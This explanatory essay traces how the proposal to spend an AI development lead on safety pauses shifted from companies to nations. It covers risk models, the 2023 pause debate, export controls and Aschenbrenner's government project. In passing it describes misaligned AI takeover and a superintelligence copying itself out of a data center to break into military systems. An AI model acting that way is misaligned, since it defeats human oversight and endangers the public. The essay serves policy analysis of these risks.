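# How the proposal to spend an AI lead on safety moved from companies to nations

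## What it means to spend a lead on safety

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field call both the companies and their systems the frontier. Some researchers expect these companies to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and worry that alignment will not be ready in time. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race between the United States and China would probably leave less time for alignment and draw resources away from safety research, and officials who feared falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

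A developer's or country's lead is the number of months a rival would need to reach its present capability. Spending that lead on safety means slowing or stopping capability work while ahead, or moving resources from it to safety, and accepting that rivals will catch up. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead". He distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down even though it will fall behind. Burning a lead requires less of a developer, and a single cautious company can do it without anyone else's agreement. But the time gained can't exceed the lead, which may be short if everyone is racing.

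Early versions of the proposal addressed the leading company. Between 2023 and 2025, writers increasingly applied it to the United States, or to a coalition of democracies, with a lead over China. That change affects how long the lead is, who decides to spend it and who has to stop.

### Why the timing matters

The general case for delaying superintelligence is that society would have more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026). Most proposals to spend a lead make the narrower claim that extra months are far more valuable just before or during an intelligence explosion than at other times.

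An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the work of improving AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a loop that needs no new chips, in which AI systems find better algorithms, which produce AI systems that can find still better ones. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance. If it yields less, the gains shrink with each generation until the rapid progress ends. The paper puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. People and institutions would not speed up along with the AI systems. The paper compares this to a century of ordinary technological change during which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

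In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models such a period with an illustrative scenario. It begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends, 18 months later at full speed, with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, and Gan assigns three quarters of the total danger to those last 3 months. Gan says these figures are assumptions, not estimates. But if danger is concentrated near the end in anything like this way, a developer with three months to spare should save them for the end.

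A second reason to save the lead for later is that more capable AI systems can do more of the safety research during a pause. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* is a third party's summary of rough working notes by the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who imagine a responsible company 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. By default, the company should keep going until its systems can automate both AI research and ongoing safety work, then pause and spend most of its lead there. This means accepting some risk of losing control before the pause. The company may have to pause earlier if its methods for containing untrustworthy systems would fail before that threshold, and with a large lead it could pause both before the threshold and at it.

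Greenblatt and Larsen would spend only part of the lead. Under their plan, humans hand the management of further AI development to the AI systems at the end of the pause, and those systems need some of the lead left to proceed safely. They do not claim that a lead of this size is enough, and they call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of the plan.

### Stopping, slowing down and moving compute

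A developer can spend its lead in several ways. It can pause the training or use of more capable systems, or it can just slow down. It can also move compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI systems) from capability research to safety research.

Gan's model helps to show what each of these does. In it, the danger per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where F is capability, dF/dt is the speed at which capability rises, and S is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. During a pause dF/dt is zero, so the second danger disappears until training resumes. The first danger remains, but it falls as S grows, because safety research continues through the pause. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety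 research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

The benefit of slowing down depends heavily on S. If nobody learned anything from safety research, moving more slowly through the same levels of capability would only mean spending more months with dangerous systems. Someone who thinks alignment research is making no useful progress therefore has little reason to spend even a long lead on it.

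Halving the share of compute a developer devotes to capability research also slows it by less than half. In Gan's model, a developer that cuts this share from 50 to 25 percent takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to finish the passage. The delay is limited because research has diminishing returns, so doubling the pace at a given capability takes four times the compute, and because the developer's total stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

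Moving compute to safety without slowing the race reduces risk less than slowing down does. Quadrupling the share of compute spent on safety makes learning only one and a half times as fast. If every company had to put a quarter of its compute into safety but kept racing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent. If the companies instead kept to a common slower pace, which stretches the 18 months to 69, it would fall to about 4 percent. This ranking depends on Gan's assumption about how quickly returns to safety compute diminish, and AI systems that were good at safety research might change it. Still, it is a reason to measure a lead mainly in months rather than in budgets.

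### The company lead and the national lead

A developer's lead over a rival is the number of months the rival would need to reach the capability the developer has today. The company lead is the leading developer's lead over its closest rival, whether domestic or foreign. The national lead is the lead of the country's best developer over its closest foreign rival. For a coalition, "foreign" means outside the coalition.

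If the leading company is domestic, the national lead is at least as long as the company's lead, because theRivals that count toward the national lead are only the foreign ones. The two leads are equal when the company's closest rival is foreign. Greenblatt (2025) separates them in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which has one plan for lead time that the US government secures and another for a leading company's own lead.

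Suppose company A is 3 months ahead of company B, a domestic rival, and 9 months ahead of the best foreign developer. Suppose also that all developers normally advance at the same steady pace. If A runs at a fraction p of that pace while a rival runs at a fraction q, a lead of L months lasts for L / (q − p) months.

| Who slows down | How | Who draws level with A first | After how many months |
|---|---|---|---|
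| A alone | stops | B | 3 |
| A alone | half speed | B | 6 |
| All domestic companies | stop | the foreign developer | 9 |
| All domestic companies | half speed | the foreign developer | 18 |

The 18 months at half speed in the last row use up the same lead as the 9-month full stop above them. In 18 months at half speed, A makes the progress it would otherwise have made in 9, so it has delayed itself by 9 months. A full stop gives A those nine months with one generation of systems, while half speed spreads the delay over several generations, each more capable than the last. If A keeps a month in reserve, as Greenblatt and Larsen advise in principle, the 9 months become 8 and the 18 become 16. With a lead of two years, the figure associated with Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for a government project, a full stop could last 24 months.

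A cannot spend its nine-month lead over the foreign developer unless B stops too. B has less to gain from stopping, because it is only six months ahead of the foreign developer. In a full stop, it would lose that lead after six months, while A would still be in front. A promise from A will not solve this problem. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic that domestic regulation could, since part of a state's role is to solve coordination problems that private companies will not solve by themselves. There is no equivalent authority between countries.

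### How a lead shrinks

The calculations in the table assume that rivals do their own work, and theft is the most abrupt way for that assumption to fail. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. If the foreign developer in the example stole A's weights, a nine-month lead could disappear in the time it takes to transfer the files, provided the thief had the chips to run the model. The forum post *We're not ready* adds that a stolen model can become more dangerous later, as people find ways to get more out of it without another expensive training run. It also describes information security as well short of what was needed and slow to fix.

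Rivals can also learn from a leader without breaking in. They can read its published methods, hire its staff, or train their own systems on its public product's answers. A leader that stops releasing models prevents some of this, but people and ideas can still move to rivals.

A slowdown can use up less of a lead when the follower depends heavily on the leader. If Chinese progress came mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, Greenblatt and Larsen point out, an early American slowdown would use up almost none of the lead, because China would slow down as well. They suggest that American companies might then simply match the pace China could manage without the leaks. A lead of the same number of months would therefore call for different decisions depending on whether the rival stays close through its own research or by copying.

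A rival may also change speed. If the foreign developer in the example doubled its pace when it saw the domestic companies stop, their nine months would become four and a half. Economic models differ on how rivals respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each run at any speed between a pause and a full race, while safety advances at its own fixed rate. In one of their equilibria, which holds when the risk of disaster is high enough, the follower always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, which is close to a formal description of spending a lead. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In Gan's model, by contrast, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

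Carlsmith argues that outright racing is not inevitable even between hostile countries. He imagines a country that sees a 50 percent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Such a country has reason to race if its rival does, but otherwise to hold back. Like Carlsmith, I find this less reassuring in practice, because a government that doubts the risk is real will rush whatever the other side does.

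The leader may not know how long its lead is, because companies use their best models internally before they release them. If the foreign developer kept its best model private for three months, a lead that looked like nine months would really be six. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden for a time, because a firm can build up a larger advantage before its rival can respond.

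Finally, the progress made in a month grows as AI development accelerates. By Gan's equations, the first 3 months of the 18-month passage cover about 4 percent of the total gain in capability, and the last 3 cover half of it. A company that stays three months ahead throughout therefore has a slight edge at the beginning and a very large one near the end. Acceleration can also shorten the time a leader can pause before a follower catches up. If the follower's own AI systems triple its speed, it can close in three months a gap that would take nine at today's pace. A lead measured before an intelligence explosion is therefore a poor guide to how long a pause could last during one.

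### Lengthening the lead from the other side

A country can also extend its national lead by slowing its foreign rival, mainly through export controls. These are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, here chiefly to China. They target compute because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to restrict. Algorithms, for example, have no bottleneck like the one in chip production. As Carlsmith notes, the supply of cutting-edge chips depends on a handful of companies, including ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips.

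In the invented example, controls might cut the foreign developer to two thirds of its normal pace. If all domestic companies then stopped, their lead would last 13.5 months instead of nine. If they ran at half speed, it would last 54 months instead of 18, because the foreign developer would gain on them only slowly. A small error in estimating the foreign developer's pace can change these results a lot.

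However, cutting a rival's chip supply slows its progress by a smaller proportion. In Gan's model, compute has diminishing returns, so a rival left with a quarter of the compute still moves at half the speed at any given level of capability. Better algorithms also make up for missing chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause reduced research overall, but AI systems that do the research could speed it up.

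Export controls don't extend a company's lead when its closest rival is in the same country. However slowly the foreign developer moves, company A still has three months before company B catches up.

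## Up to 2023: the leading company slows down, and the lead over China enters the argument

AI companies made the early promises to slow down or step aside, and they mostly had other companies in mind as rivals. During 2023, after ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI, people debating a pause increasingly asked how it would affect the American lead over China.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

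OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in 2018. The company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The terms would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

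This promise applies when OpenAI is behind, and doesn't require it to slow down while it leads. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI writes that it must be at the cutting edge to have an effect. The clause could still help a leader use its lead for safety work, because the lead grows when a follower drops out. In the earlier example, if company B stopped competing, company A could pause for nine months instead of three, and B's staff could help with the safety work. But the clause doesn't require A to pause, and OpenAI's only protection against helping a reckless winner is that it can choose whom to help.

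OpenAI also decides when the clause applies. It named no outsider to judge whether another project is safety-conscious or how close that project is to AGI, and it remains free to race against anyone it considers careless. The clause does not distinguish between American and foreign projects. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

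In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Holden Karnofsky imagined a cautious company, "Magma", that could build world-changing AI within a year and had between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy something comparable. He wanted Magma to use that time to work on alignment and security, and to make deals with other companies, including mergers, so that it would worry less about them racing ahead.

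OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, said that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", because a slower transition is easier to make safe. Even if the technical problems didn't require slowing down, society might need the time to adapt. At some point, the most advanced developers might also have to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute for new models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* also puts coordination among the leading developers first.

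So the leading developers would agree among themselves to slow down together. OpenAI didn't promise to slow down alone, and it didn't define a critical juncture or say who would declare one. Governments would have insight into the largest training runs, but OpenAI didn't ask them to order a pause.

In the same document, OpenAI also warned briefly that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, as a misaligned system could. The company drew no conclusion about pausing from this. But someone who takes both dangers seriously has a reason to slow down and a reason to stop slowing down before such a regime gets ahead.

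The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that OpenAI's promises would bind it. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change started to be a real threat, a promise that would let the company decide when the threat had become real.

Anthropic, a competitor whose founders had left OpenAI, described a different kind of pause in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published in March. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. An independent organization would evaluate the models' capabilities and safety. Under such a commitment, Anthropic would pause on its own authority for as long as the safety work took. A company that spends a lead, by contrast, resumes when a rival is about to catch up, even if the safety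 work is unfinished. Anthropic did not explain what it would do if a less careful company overtook it during the pause. The commitment became part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which its chief executive presented that November in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause.

Anthropic also considered that alignment might be nearly impossible. In that case it would gather the evidence and alert the world's institutions so that they could stop the development of dangerous AI. It warned that races could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy systems, but it named no rival country.

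Anthropic also had a reason to stay near the front. It thought that many serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers working far behind the frontier couldn't study them. On a small scale, it did give up an advantage with its own first model. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude when the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. Because Anthropic held back a product but continued its research, it gave up more of a commercial lead than a technical one.

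### The open letter and the objection about China

People outside the companies were also starting to argue for slowing down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) noted that one response to the fear of a world-ending machine is to build a harmless one first. She thought it was at least worth considering how to stop anyone from building the dangerous one.

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known request for a pause, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange it quickly. Labs and independent experts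 would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter quotes OpenAI's February remark that developers might "at some point" need to limit the growth of compute, and says that point "is now".

Under the letter's proposal, leaders and followers would stop at the same time, so if everyone complied, their relative positions would not change and no one would be spending a lead. The letter mentions no country, and it calls for an immediate pause, however far off dangerous capabilities may be. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested that the labs might like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure.

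Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, objected within weeks. He opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. Schmidt did not spell out the reasoning, but it needs several steps:

1. American companies would stop, either voluntarily or because their government made them.
2. Chinese companies would keep going.
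3. China would therefore gain up to six months on the United States.
4. The harm from a stronger Chinese position would outweigh whatever safety the six months bought.

Schmidt objected to stopping while others carried on, but he told the Australian Financial Review that people might be understating the risks. He wanted the industry to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails. He was less keen on government regulation, which he expected to be clumsy because few officials understood the technology.

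The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that nobody "wins" by developing a powerful system they may be unable to control, and that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. The first answer challenges the fourth step, because a lead in building something uncontrollable is worth little. But a government that expects to control its own systems won't accept that answer.

The second answer depends on the size of the American lead, which the institute didn't estimate. If China kept working during a six-month American pause, a 24-month lead would shrink to 18 months, and a 9-month lead to 3. In both cases China would benefit, as Schmidt says, but wouldn't catch up, as the institute says. The answer also becomes weaker as the pause gets longer. The letter called for *at least* six months, and the institute admits in the FAQ that the governance measures it recommends would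 certainly take longer.

The labs didn't pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already said he preferred regulation. In September, when the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom". He had not expected the letter to stop them.

### The surgical pause

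That same month, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, held a debate on whether to push for a pause. The announcement, *Debate series*, said the open letter had drawn attention to slowing AI, even though it seemed unlikely to succeed. Alexander summarized the debate in *Pause For Thought* (October 2023). The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed on what a pause was, whether it could work and whether it would help.

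None of the contributors defended the six-month pause that the letter had requested, and Alexander gave three reasons. First, labs would probably need more than six months to prepare their next large training runs anyway. Second, chips would keep improving during a pause, and this build-up of unused computing power, called a compute overhang, might make capability jump when training resumed. Third, if America paused and China did not, America would end up where it started, with China closer behind. Alexander sorted the contributions into five positions, which differ in how they deal with such a rival.

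| Position | What stops, and for how long | What happens to countries that keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Training of the largest models, for six months or somewhat longer | They gain the length of the pause |
| Surgical pause | The leading labs, just before AI becomes dangerous | The pause ends before they catch up |
| Regulatory pause | Frontier models, until a regulator is ready | They lose access to chips unless they cooperate or set up regulators of their own |
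| Total stop | Frontier development, for as long as possible | They lose access to chips, and may face stronger coercion |
| No pause | Nothing | They gain nothing from a pause |

The surgical pause comes closest to spending a lead. Its main benefit is time for alignment research, and researchers can learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so the best moment to stop is just before AI becomes dangerous. Its main drawback is that others catch up, so it should end before they do. In Alexander's example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years away from doing the same, which makes the right length for the pause "1.9999 years".

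A surgical pause works only if someone can recognize the moment before danger and knows the size of the lead. Its advocates suggested being very conservative about both, which can lose much of the benefit. If the best guess was a two-year lead but the truth could be anywhere from one year to three, only a pause of less than a year would be safe in every case, and at least two years of a three-year lead would go unused. The argument for waiting also depends on whether alignment research needs better models. The few alignment researchers Alexander had asked still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

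Alexander wrote that the leading lab could in theory carry out a surgical pause alone, and that OpenAI and, in its earlier days, DeepMind had promised something similar. He added that coordination would allow a longer pause. It would add more time than this suggests, because the two years in his example are the West's lead over China, while a lab that paused alone could use only its own lead over the next Western lab.

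In an email to Alexander, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI governance, gave a reason to worry about China that doesn't depend on its values or on how careful its labs are. He thought leading labs needed to be on friendly terms to avoid racing near the end, which would be easier if there were few of them and they were all in the West or, ideally, in the United States. He also pointed out that the American government might cancel the pause if it noticed China catching up. A pause meant to last until AGI could then end early, with labs rushing to use all the computing power that had built up.

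In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) opposed any pause, partly because of the same deadline. She argues that a pause would send the least safety-conscious researchers to countries that had not joined it, and that those countries would invest more to get ahead while they could. Their progress would set a date by which the pause had to end. As that date approached, political pressure would make it hard to lift the pause gradually, and progress afterwards could be dangerously fast. If she is right, a two-year lead allows much less than two years of pause, because rivals would close the gap faster than before and the leader would need to reserve some months to restart slowly.

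Belrose also rejected a global pause, although it would remove the problem of outside rivals. She thought the institutions needed to enforce one would create too great a risk of permanent global tyranny. Matthew Barnett, another participant, warned that a temporary pause could last much longer than its supporters intended, as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests had.

Alexander thought the fear of tyranny was silly, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or having no effect. In the comments, Gerald Monroe took the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that countries would not hold back. David Manheim, who favored a regulatory pause, replied that more countries would have nuclear weapons without arms treaties. Manheim later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued.

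Alexander also thought the objection "China will never agree" was no reason to avoid negotiations. The United States could start work on a treaty and sign only if enough other countries did. He was willing to try a regulatory or surgical pause. He would support a strong pause if other countries cooperated, and otherwise a weaker one that didn't put the West behind hostile countries.

### What domestic rules would cost the lead

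Stein-Perlman (2023) looked at the government's side of this problem in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, six days before the debate opened. He asked how much American rules would slow American AI compared with foreign AI, and how bad that would be. He often used "China" to mean any foreign country, though he considered China itself the most relevant.

A national rule binds every domestic lab, so the lead that matters to the government is the one its labs hold over developers it can't regulate. This is one reason the national lead became more important as the discussion moved from voluntary pauses to regulation.

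The United States could require labs to report incidents, or clarify their legal liability, without slowing them down. Limits on publishing research or sharing model weights could even lengthen its lead. Stein-Perlman was concerned about rules that do slow progress, such as strict limits on large training runs. If leading labs already do what such a rule requires, it will do little to slow them or to improve safety.

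A rule that slows AI labs shrinks the American lead by the delay to American labs minus the delay to Chinese ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule delays American labs by six months and Chinese labs by two, because the Chinese labs have less American research to build on. The American lead shrinks by four months. It would shrink by the full six if Chinese progress didn't depend on American work, and not at all if China adopted the same rule, which Stein-Perlman thought very unlikely. Labs might also move abroad to escape the rule, and he didn't know how easily they could.

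How much those four months matter depends on how far behind China is and how much worse it would be for China to catch up. Stein-Perlman had the impression that leading American labs were a lot safer than leading Chinese ones. He also thought Chinese control of powerful AI would be moderately worse than American control, but he gave this less weight than safety. A shrinking lead might also prompt Washington to repeal the rule.

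He listed one more drawback, which applies even if China never catches up. Any lead time the United States uses now can't be used later, when strict rules might do more good. This applies the surgical pause's argument about timing to a government.

Stein-Perlman tentatively concluded that the United States should slow foreign progress and avoid slowing its own leading labs much. He would change his mind if foreign labs were further behind than he believed, or if the leading labs were less safe by comparison. He had written the post quickly and presented these judgments as guesses. The argument depends heavily on the one about safety, because losing some of the lead to Chinese labs would do much less harm if they were about as careful as American ones.

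### How far behind China seemed, and the chip controls

People arguing about China in 2023 disagreed about its position and had few measurements to settle the question. Schmidt treated six months as enough to matter, while the Future of Life Institute treated it as too short for anyone to catch up. Alexander's two years came from a hypothetical example, but he wrote that China had so far only copied American advances and had yet to show that it could do cutting-edge research. A reader of *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* recommended a *Foreign Affairs* article on the "illusion" of China's AI prowess. Another reader expected China to steal whatever the United States developed, which would make the lead short however good Chinese research was.

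The most visible Chinese product at the time was Ernie Bot, a chatbot that the company Baidu launched in March 2023. According to Prakash, it disappointed investors and Baidu lost $3 billion in market value, although the company later improved the chatbot. A poor launch is weak evidence of a long national lead, because it shows little about how quickly a company can improve. In *Regulate or Compete?*, the case for rules that slow innovation depended partly on whether the American lead was large enough to allow them, which no one could judge with much confidence. Three years later, the US Commerce Department put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

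Policy could also change the length of the lead. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department had restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated concern was mainly China's military, and it did not have an AI pause in mind. But with the controls in place, someone who wanted to spend a national lead on safety could hope to lengthen it first, instead of only estimating it and staying within that estimate.

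Stein-Perlman asked how long China would need to catch up, allowing for future export controls that might be stronger than the existing ones. The answer depended on how well officials enforced the controls, whether Chinese companies could rent the chips through foreign cloud services, and how many they could obtain illegally. The existing controls' first year gave some reason to doubt their effectiveness. Nvidia soon sold China a modified chip that stayed just within the limits, which the Commerce Department tightened in October 2023.

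In the pause debate, chip controls also became a way to deal with countries that refused to join one. Those who described a workable pause generally wanted governments to monitor advanced chips at home and withhold them from countries outside the agreement. In Manheim's version, a country could keep its access to chips by cooperating with foreign regulators or setting up its own. China had no such option under the 2022 controls. Alexander expected a ban on chip exports to slow other countries only a little, and thought their own chips would eventually be good enough.

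## June 2024: Aschenbrenner's government project and its two-year lead

In the pause debate of 2023, people mostly brought up China as a reason not to pause. In his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner instead argued that the United States and its allies needed a large lead over China partly so that they could slow down later, when AI became most dangerous. He did not trust private companies to manage this, and he predicted that the US government would take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

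Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a personal blog's review of his forecasts, he said the reasons included a security memo he had sent to the board. He published the essay on June 4 and discussed it in a long Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He expected AGI around 2027, an intelligence explosion under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

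Aschenbrenner did not support the 2023 pause. In a note to *IIIc. Superalignment*, the alignment chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he says he had argued against policies like an AI pause and calls himself a strong optimist that the alignment problem is solvable. But his plan resembles the surgical pause that Alexander had described eight months earlier, except that a government would decide on the pause instead of the leading lab.

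### Why democracies need a lead

The argument starts with military power. In the Gulf War, a US-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, or more than ten years of progress per year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would give at least as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

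Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead could even overcome nuclear deterrence. The leading country could locate the other side's submarines, sabotage its weapons with swarms of tiny drones, and build enough interceptors to stop the remaining missiles. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of a few months might be enough, because AI could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time.

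Aschenbrenner thought China could still compete in AI despite export controls, which many people in 2024 doubted. Chinese factories could already make chips with the same generation of manufacturing process as Nvidia's A100, and he thought Huawei's chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. China could afford the difference, since manufacturing the processors is a small part of the cost of a data center. He expected electric power to limit the largest data centers more than chips would. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

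America's main advantage was in algorithms. Aschenbrenner thought that within a few years it might be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he considered the labs' security so poor that China could steal their methods. It could also steal the weights of a model able to do AI research and use them to start its own intelligence explosion. If it then took fewer precautions than the United States, it might reach superintelligence first.

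Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement with China to go slowly would be too easy to break. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained a decisive advantage by secretly building more. With superintelligence, a head start of a few months might be decisive, so each side would be tempted to restart in secret and would suspect the other of doing so. He adds that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by winning.

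Aschenbrenner calls a lead held by an alliance of democracies the main and perhaps the only hope. The alliance could "cash in" parts of that lead, if necessary, to get safety right.

### What the extra months are for

Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, because fear of China's intelligence explosion would make the United States race through its own. He thinks a two-year lead would give it time to slow down, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance that the systems are safe. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the government's role, he imagines officials considering a three-month delay to a single training run because some measurements of alignment look ambiguous.

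If China advances at a steady pace and steals nothing, and American progress stops during the delay, the figures combine as follows.

| American lead at the start | After a 3-month delay | After a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | China is 1 month ahead | China is 4 months ahead |
| 24 months | 21 months of lead remain | 18 months of lead remain |

The United States could delay several training runs and still be ahead if it had a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead even the shorter delay would let China overtake it. Six months is also a long time compared with the intelligence explosion, since Aschenbrenner thinks AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year.

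Aschenbrenner expects the choice to be harder than it looks in the table. In his three-month example, the officials are still deciding when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He therefore treats security as a condition for any slowdown.

None of these figures is an estimate of the lead in 2024. Aschenbrenner says in a note that a Chinese model, Yi-Large, seemed to have reached GPT-4's level more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Release dates are a rough measure, but they suggest the two-year lead did not exist yet. The United States would first have to create it by securing its labs and building faster than China.

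He wants the time because he expects current alignment methods to stop working during the explosion. Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate answers and reinforcing the ones they prefer. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a language it had invented, the raters could not tell whether the code contained a security hole. Failures could also do more harm than a chatbot's offensive answer, since a superintelligence might copy itself out of the data center and break into military systems. Aschenbrenner also expects systems that reason in readable English to give way to systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

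Aschenbrenner expects AI to do part of the work of solving alignment. People would align systems somewhat more capable than humans, check that those systems are trustworthy, and then use millions of copies to work out how to align the next generation. Progress might be slower than when AI is used to improve capabilities, because alignment research has fewer clear measures of success. He therefore wants labs to be ready to put a large share of their compute into alignment research, and to have very high confidence in their methods before each large step up in capability.

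Safety research would compete with other uses of the lead. Aschenbrenner also wants to use that time to build defenses against new weapons, and he wants the lead to convince China that it cannot win and should accept a settlement. These aims can conflict, because he would offer the settlement once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, and a long American delay could make that less clear.

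### Why the companies can't spend the national lead alone

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner writes that "we" may want to spend some of "our lead" on safety, but that Western labs "will need to coordinate to do so". The lead belongs to the United States and its allies, but the companies would have to slow down to spend it.

Like company A in the earlier example, a lab that stops alone can use only its lead over its domestic rival. If that lead is two months, the lab has no more margin for safety than Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month national lead would give, even if its country is two years ahead of China. He expected rising costs to leave only two or three leading developers, which would make an agreement among them easier, but a single refusal would still ruin it.

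OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that the leading developers could coordinate among themselves, but Aschenbrenner doubted that they would. He thought competition could push all of them to race through the intelligence explosion, and that some would be willing to neglect safety in any case. No lab had yet shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety. OpenAI, for example, had promised his former team 20 percent of its compute but dissolved the team three weeks before the essay appeared, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

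Aschenbrenner didn't think regulation could manage an intelligence explosion either. He compared the task to fighting a war, because the situation might change every week and someone would have to make life-or-death decisions from ambiguous data. A regulator that takes years to evaluate systems and agree on standards would be too slow.

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to make government involvement necessary. A private company probably could not stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model if that became its top priority. Protecting the weights would take extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work in secure facilities and physical defense of the data centers. A company whose weights had been stolen would gain little from being careful, because everyone's safety would then depend on how careful the thieves were.

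Aschenbrenner also objects to giving executives so much power. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence, and thinks the head of a private lab could use it to overthrow the government. He writes that special arrangements for governing AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days after about 700 employees threatened to resign. He contrasts these arrangements with the courts, the constitution and the military chain of command, which had lasted for centuries.

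If the government merged the labs, they would no longer need to coordinate. With no domestic rival left, the merged project's lead would be the national lead, and it could stop for up to 24 months instead of two. But if the people in charge of the project chose to race, no independent American lab would be left that could choose to slow down.

### The project and the coalition around it

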